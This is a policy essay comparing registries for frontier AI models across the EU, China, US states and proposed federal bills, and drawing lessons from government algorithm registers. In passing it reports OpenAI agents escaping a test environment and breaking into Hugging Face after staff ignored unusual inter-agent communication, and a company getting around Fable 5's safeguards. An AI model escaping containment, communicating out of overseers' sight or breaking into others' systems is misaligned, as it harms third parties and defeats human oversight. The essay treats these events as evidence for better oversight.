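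Developers often release many versions of a model, so the design groups them into families. A new version needs a complete entry only if it exceeds the family's most capable member by some margin, such as 20 per cent more computing power. Otherwise the developer just reports its name. If officials compared each version with the one before, a developer could use 15 per cent more computing power each time and double it after five versions without writing another complete entry. Comparing each version with the last one that had a complete entry would prevent this.

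Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration during development, because a model could escape control in testing, but thought this would need far more staff and cooperation. Officials would keep almost everything confidential, and the public could only look up whether a model was registered. Businesses would have to make sure that the models they used were registered. Those that used unregistered models could be fined, as could the developers. The registry would set no safety standards and issue no licences.

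### What the law requires now

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to this design. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold, which the European Commission is reviewing, is a tenth of the one McKernon and colleagues propose. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under *Article 52*, the developer can argue for an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported, and it says that a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be decisive.

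The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no deadline for the first list and does not specify what an entry must contain.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to correct problems, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

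The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other developers received them, but that the Commission did not publish the full list.

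The EU will have a separate database of high-risk AI systems, such as software that decides who gets a benefit. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory, because other parts of the act contain the safety requirements. It covers uses of AI, so an entry might name a welfare office's software but reveal little about the frontier model inside it. The rules for high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities will do much of the checking, and many are behind schedule. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact.

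#### China

China has required filings for longer. Under rules it announced in 2021 and extended in the next two years, companies must file algorithms that generate content or could influence public opinion, as McKernon and colleagues explain. Companies report the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment. The 2021 rules give them ten days after publication to file, but in practice the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, expects the companies behind chatbots and similar public services to file before launch.

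The regulator publishes the names of the filed services but not the self-assessments. It can cancel a filing that contains false information and fine the company up to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large developer, but losing permission to operate would cost far more. This makes registration a real condition of release, as Hadfield and colleagues wanted, but the main purpose of the system is to control effects on public opinion. Even with a complete set of filings, officials could know very little about whether a model can help someone attack a computer network.

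#### American states

California passed its law, SB 53, in 2025. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to make the largest AI companies disclose more, following the principle "trust, but verify". The companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, frontier AI laws in the American states and abroad are converging on published safety frameworks.

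These laws have companies publish on their own websites, so anyone who wants a complete list has to compile it. Illinois has gone further by explicitly covering model development, though the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin when a company releases a model, according to Huxiu.

| | What the public can see | Who can check it | If information is false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
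| EU, models with systemic risk | A list of models, without trade secrets | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | Fines; the Commission can add a model itself |
| EU, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Basic and contact details | Mostly national authorities | Fines |
| China | Names of filed services | The Cyberspace Administration | Cancelled filing and a small fine |
| California | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | The attorney general, who can sue | Up to $1 million for each violation |
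| New York, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal registry of frontier models. Companies voluntarily let the government test their models and can stop at any time, according to the think tank Third Way. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does the testing, has a budget of $15 million.

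The government can still act against a model. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Third Way explains that officials had not systematically evaluated the model or found it more dangerous than others. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had played no part in the earlier tests.

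Members of Congress have since proposed three bills to replace this arrangement. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
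| Main sponsors | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who would test models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Conditions for release | Model must meet federal safety standards | Regulator must approve the model | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, according to Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would also cover models that a company uses only internally, limit how fast companies may increase their models' abilities, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others.

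The political mood has shifted quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft from June that would have overridden some state laws for three years and kept testing voluntary. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that in July the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act still promised uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

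None of the three bills is mainly about a registry, but each would need some form of one, because a regulator can't block a model it doesn't know about. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not lawfully release a model it had failed to report. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start only after 18 months, so if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, several generations of models later. The Commerce Secretary could, however, order an emergency halt almost immediately.

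### Testing the lessons from government

#### Missing entries

Public bodies often left algorithms out of their registers, even when legally required to list them, partly because they did not know which ones they had. Frontier developers do not have this excuse, because a training run above 10²⁵ operations is a major investment and someone at the company tracks the computing power it uses.

Reluctance to register remains, and the consequences of registering could increase it. When the White House attached safeguards to the "high-impact" label in the US inventory, agencies moved some sensitive uses out of that category. A developer could similarly keep a training run just below the threshold or argue that its model is an exception. The EU has an advantage over the US inventory here because the Commission, not the developer, makes the final decision.

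The larger gap is unreleased models. The AI Act does not apply to models that a company uses only for research or development before placing them on the market. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing some of them internally and did not intend to release them, so Huxiu questions whether the act's duties applied. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Even a complete registry of publicly released models could have left officials unprepared for the break-in.

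In 2024, McKernon and colleagues foresaw this kind of accident but postponed the remedy because it was expensive. The events of 2026 weaken the case for postponing it. A short notice when a company starts using a model above the threshold internally would let officials know that the model exists and whom to call. They would not need a full entry for every experiment.

#### False entries

Public bodies have published register entries that were wrong or flattering, as the Dutch probation service did for OxRec, and nobody outside the agency had to check them. A company selling a product has an even stronger motive to describe it favourably.

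Hadfield and colleagues would punish deception, and McKernon and colleagues would have customers verify that a model is registered. But a customer can verify only that an entry exists, and a false entry can be punished only if someone discovers that it is false. McKernon and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which paid $4.3 billion after installing software that cheated emissions tests. Independent researchers exposed the cheating by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The registry McKernon and colleagues propose would include no such check at first, although in the US system for dangerous pathogens, another of their examples, officials confirm the information with inspections.

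The Commission can make this kind of check because it can evaluate a model itself, but it may still struggle to compare what companies tell it. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that developers still partly define what counts as a safe model, a conclusive test or enough testing, and do not have to disclose these definitions as decisions.

The number of attempts in a test affects what a developer can truthfully report. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 100 attempts. A developer that stops after 50 attempts has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no success, and could then truthfully report that it found no sign of the ability. After 500 attempts, that chance falls below 1 per cent. Two companies could therefore make the same accurate statement from very different evidence. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such testing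 choices, which would let outsiders see them without requiring companies to test in a particular way. A registry could start by collecting the number of attempts in each test.

#### Entries without a history

Researchers who compared three years of the US inventory could not tell whether hundreds of missing systems had been withdrawn, renamed or merged. Frontier models raise the same problem more often, because a company can retrain a model or alter its safeguards without renaming it.

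McKernon and colleagues propose a registry that would give each model version a unique name and record whether it is on the market or recalled. They recognise that a developer could weaken an old model's security years after release. The twice-yearly updates they propose would eventually reveal this, but their design does not require officials to keep earlier answers, and only officials could compare them. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports, which McKernon and colleagues considered too burdensome.

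Keeping dated copies of every entry would take almost no effort, since developers would have no extra work to do. The copies would be most useful for recording changes that make a model riskier without making it larger, such as dropping a filter or letting it act on its own for longer, because a rule based on computing power would not require a new entry for them.

#### Findings without the power to compel

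The Swedish benefits agency could keep using its risk score for years after an inspectorate criticised it, because the inspectorate could not order the agency to stop. The AI Act's enforcement powers are much stronger than those in most arrangements for government algorithms, because the Commission can order changes and require a company to withdraw a model.

A legal power also needs staff who can use it, and there was no report of the White House budget office acting against agencies that missed its April 2026 deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argues that requiring checks before release in the United States would bind companies only as far as CAISI has the capacity to test their models. If five developers each released four models a year, CAISI's $15 million would come to $750,000 a model, assuming it paid for no other work.

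The June directive on Fable 5 showed that the government could suspend a model worldwide but had no regular process for deciding when to do so. A registry with test results for all the leading models would at least have let officials compare Fable 5 with its competitors before they acted.

### Where the comparison with government is weak

Companies are less likely than governments to be open voluntarily. A Dutch minister has to answer parliament's questions about a fraud score, but a company's chief executive has no such duty, although a committee may invite or summon them. Much of what a company knows is also commercially valuable. Enforcement is easier against companies, however, because a regulator can fine a company without moving public money from one office to another, and can keep its product off the market without interrupting a public service.

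The small number of companies matters even more, because a small team of officials could know each one well, read every entry and call someone about a blank field. The Dutch register has to cover hundreds of public bodies, while the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. Algorithm registers have suffered from having no particular reader with a duty to act, but a frontier registry could have one from the start.

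However, the inspection of OxRec took about ten months, and a frontier developer may replace its leading model in less time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. An inspector would then examine how a company tests its models, protects them and decides on their release. These practices should change more slowly than the models do.

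A list of models and a file on each developer can work together, since the list shows which products exist and the file shows how the developer makes decisions. Rules for developers alone would make it harder to find out which version of a model was involved in an incident.

People who lose a benefit know that something has happened to them, even if they don't know that an algorithm picked them. But some of the dangers that frontier registries are meant to limit, such as help with a biological weapon, may produce no complaints until the damage is severe. This is a reason to rely less on members of the public reading the registry and more on testing the models.

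### What outside evaluators can see

Unlike state auditors, evaluators of frontier models can often run a model on thousands of test cases, sometimes before its release. But they usually cannot read the training data, the code or the company's internal discussions.

The independent evaluator METR investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together during the Hugging Face break-in. This went well beyond putting questions to a finished model. Such an investigation depends on records that the company holds, and this one took place after the damage was done.

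Some of the most useful evidence concerned what staff knew and did. Huxiu reports that safety experts found OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communication in tests in May, two months before the break-in, and had let the training continue. An investigator would need internal messages or interviews to discover this, because running the model would not reveal it. A registry entry would have revealed it only if the form had asked about warnings during training and the staff had answered candidly.

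Evaluators need the developer's permission unless a law gives them a right of access. The Commission now has such a right, and officials are discussing how to use it. The European AI Office has planned a workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which evaluators work inside the company, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in frontier laboratories, as Martino Lena notes.

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) identify the task force as the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

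An auditor may be reluctant to criticise the company that hired it for fear of losing a customer. McKernon and colleagues note that credit rating agencies contributed to the financial crisis of 2008, and that investigators blamed shortcomings in Boeing's self-certification for problems with its aircraft. They want government staff to run the registry. Supporters of private auditing reply that government moves too slowly. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, favours a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. That could work if verifiers were penalised for their mistakes, but some disasters are so rare that they might never test the verifiers' work. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be both faster and more independent because there are so few developers.

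### Objections to registries

Registration places a small burden on the largest companies, which already write most of this information down for their own purposes. McKernon and colleagues limit the burden further by asking only for existing information and letting developers group versions into families. Developers may still object that registration takes time away from research, and this objection becomes stronger if the threshold stays fixed while computing power gets cheaper, because universities and start-ups would then have to register models far behind the frontier. Officials would have to raise the threshold regularly, which they could easily promise and then neglect. If they kept raising it, however, some dangerous models could fall below it, since developers learn to get more ability from the same computing power.

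A central store of technical secrets would also attract spies and thieves. Hadfield and colleagues therefore propose leaving the model itself with the developer and keeping the descriptions confidential. Some details, such as the results of tests for dangerous abilities, could help an attacker even if they had no commercial value.

The proposals underrate a drawback of complete confidentiality, which is that outsiders couldn't spot problems in the entries. Outside reporters and researchers were the ones who noticed that entries in the US inventory had changed or contradicted each other. McKernon and colleagues list less public scrutiny as an advantage of a private registry, because one would be quicker to set up. A better registry would publish each model's name, developer, release date, status and change history, along with the kinds of tests it had undergone, while officials kept the test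 details, security measures and technical design confidential. None of the published items would help anyone copy a model.

Companies may also shape the rules in their own favour. They know the technology better than officials do, and some help write the laws. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under current law. Hadfield and colleagues disclosed that Hadfield had advised OpenAI since 2018, though their proposal would have placed a new duty on the company.

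A registry could make this problem worse if officials adopted the developers' definitions along with their data. It could also reduce the problem by giving the government its own experts and information, which is one reason McKernon and colleagues oppose outsourcing the work. Much depends on whether those experts can run their own tests or only read what companies send them.

The government record most strongly supports the objection that a registry may reassure people without making them safer. Cath and Jansen warned of this when Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers, and Amsterdam's entry for its welfare model proved them right. McKernon and colleagues' design would increase this risk for frontier models. They suggest that developers of registered models could display a logo, which they compare to the padlock that web browsers show for secure sites. Customers would probably think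 somebody had found the model safe, but the registry would have no safety standards, so the logo would show only that the developer had submitted the registration form.

Proponents answer that registration is a first step, and that governments need basic information before they can write sensible standards. That was a fair reply in 2023, when officials could not have named every company training a large model, but it is less convincing in countries that already know the main developers. The Dutch ministries also treated their list of algorithms as a first step, and years later they could not name an algorithm that anyone had fixed because of it. If a government issues a logo, it could at least print beside it whether an independent evaluator has tested the model, and when.
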